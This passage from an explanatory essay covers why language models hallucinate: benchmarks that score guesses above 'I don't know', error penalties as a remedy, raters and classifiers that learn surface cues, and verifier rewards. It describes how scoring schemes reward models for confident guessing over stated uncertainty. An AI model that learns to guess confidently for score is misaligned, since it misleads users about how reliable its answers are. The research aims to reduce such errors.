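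The result doesn't make errors inevitable for assistants either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. But people who write obituaries know when the person was born, so they express no more doubt than the friends who inspected the cars. To avoid inventing dates, a model has to stop matching its training text, however accurate that text is. This is a stronger objection to the real-continuation rule than bad pages are, because better filtering can't fix it.

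### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit what they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only WildBench could give any credit for "I don't know".

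On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, then someone who is right with probability $p$ should answer only if

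$$p-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A model that is 60% sure about the belt should answer when there is no penalty for a mistake. If the penalty is 3 points, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline.

The researchers tested four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to see how scoring affects a method for reducing errors. Each model answered twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four made fewer errors but also got lower accuracy scores. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. When one point was subtracted for each error, its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

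When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the method helped all four models at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, each model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful method look harmful, but not how often developers have rejected such a method for that reason. Developers do choose training data partly by benchmark scores, as they did for the DCLM corpus, so benchmarks that reward guessing may influence which real text a model learns from as well as how it behaves afterwards.

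### Raters and verifiers

In preference data, raters can reward "I don't know" directly by marking it as better than a confident made-up answer. But they miss errors they can't check, and they can approve wrong answers that sound convincing.

A classifier can learn the wrong thing even when every label is correct. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers to tell *TruthfulQA*'s true answers from its false ones, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and length typical of a true one. A classifier built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters picked the true answer only 26.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned what true answers in the training set looked like. After training on a cleaned version of the training set, it reached 45.0%.

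A verifier, a program that checks an answer directly, doesn't depend on what most people believe. In the two-version model above, a verifier whose labels are right 90% of the time gives the correct answer a lead of 2.20, even on a subject where 60% of web pages repeat a myth. This assumes its mistakes are random. If it makes the same mistake every time, the reward will favour that mistake.

Li and colleagues trained a head on 3,462 pairs of automatically checked outputs. Using it to choose among 16 captions reduced the share of chosen captions that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 percentage points, and by 4.1 points on prompts left out of training.

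About 32% of the chosen captions mentioned an absent object, down from about 37%. A perfect choice from the same captions would have lowered this to about 8%. The checker that labelled the training captions also graded the results, so the test shows that the captions named fewer absent objects, but not that they were more accurate in other ways or equally informative.

It is also unclear how much the labels help when a developer trains the captioning model itself. After one round of preference training, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with verified pairs and to 41.2% with randomly ordered ones. But the share of all mentioned objects that were absent fell from 8.3% to 7.3% with verified pairs and only to 8.2% with randomly ordered ones.

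Verifiers can also have the same fault as the benchmarks. If a program gives 1 for the right part and 0 for anything else, a model trained on its rewards will learn to name the belt whether it is 60% or 95% sure. Subtracting points for errors would correct this, but the size of the penalty depends on how much harm a mistake does. Replacing a good belt wastes some money, while a wrong answer about an elevator's weight limit, an example from Kalai and colleagues, could injure someone. A developer has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other before the program can score either.
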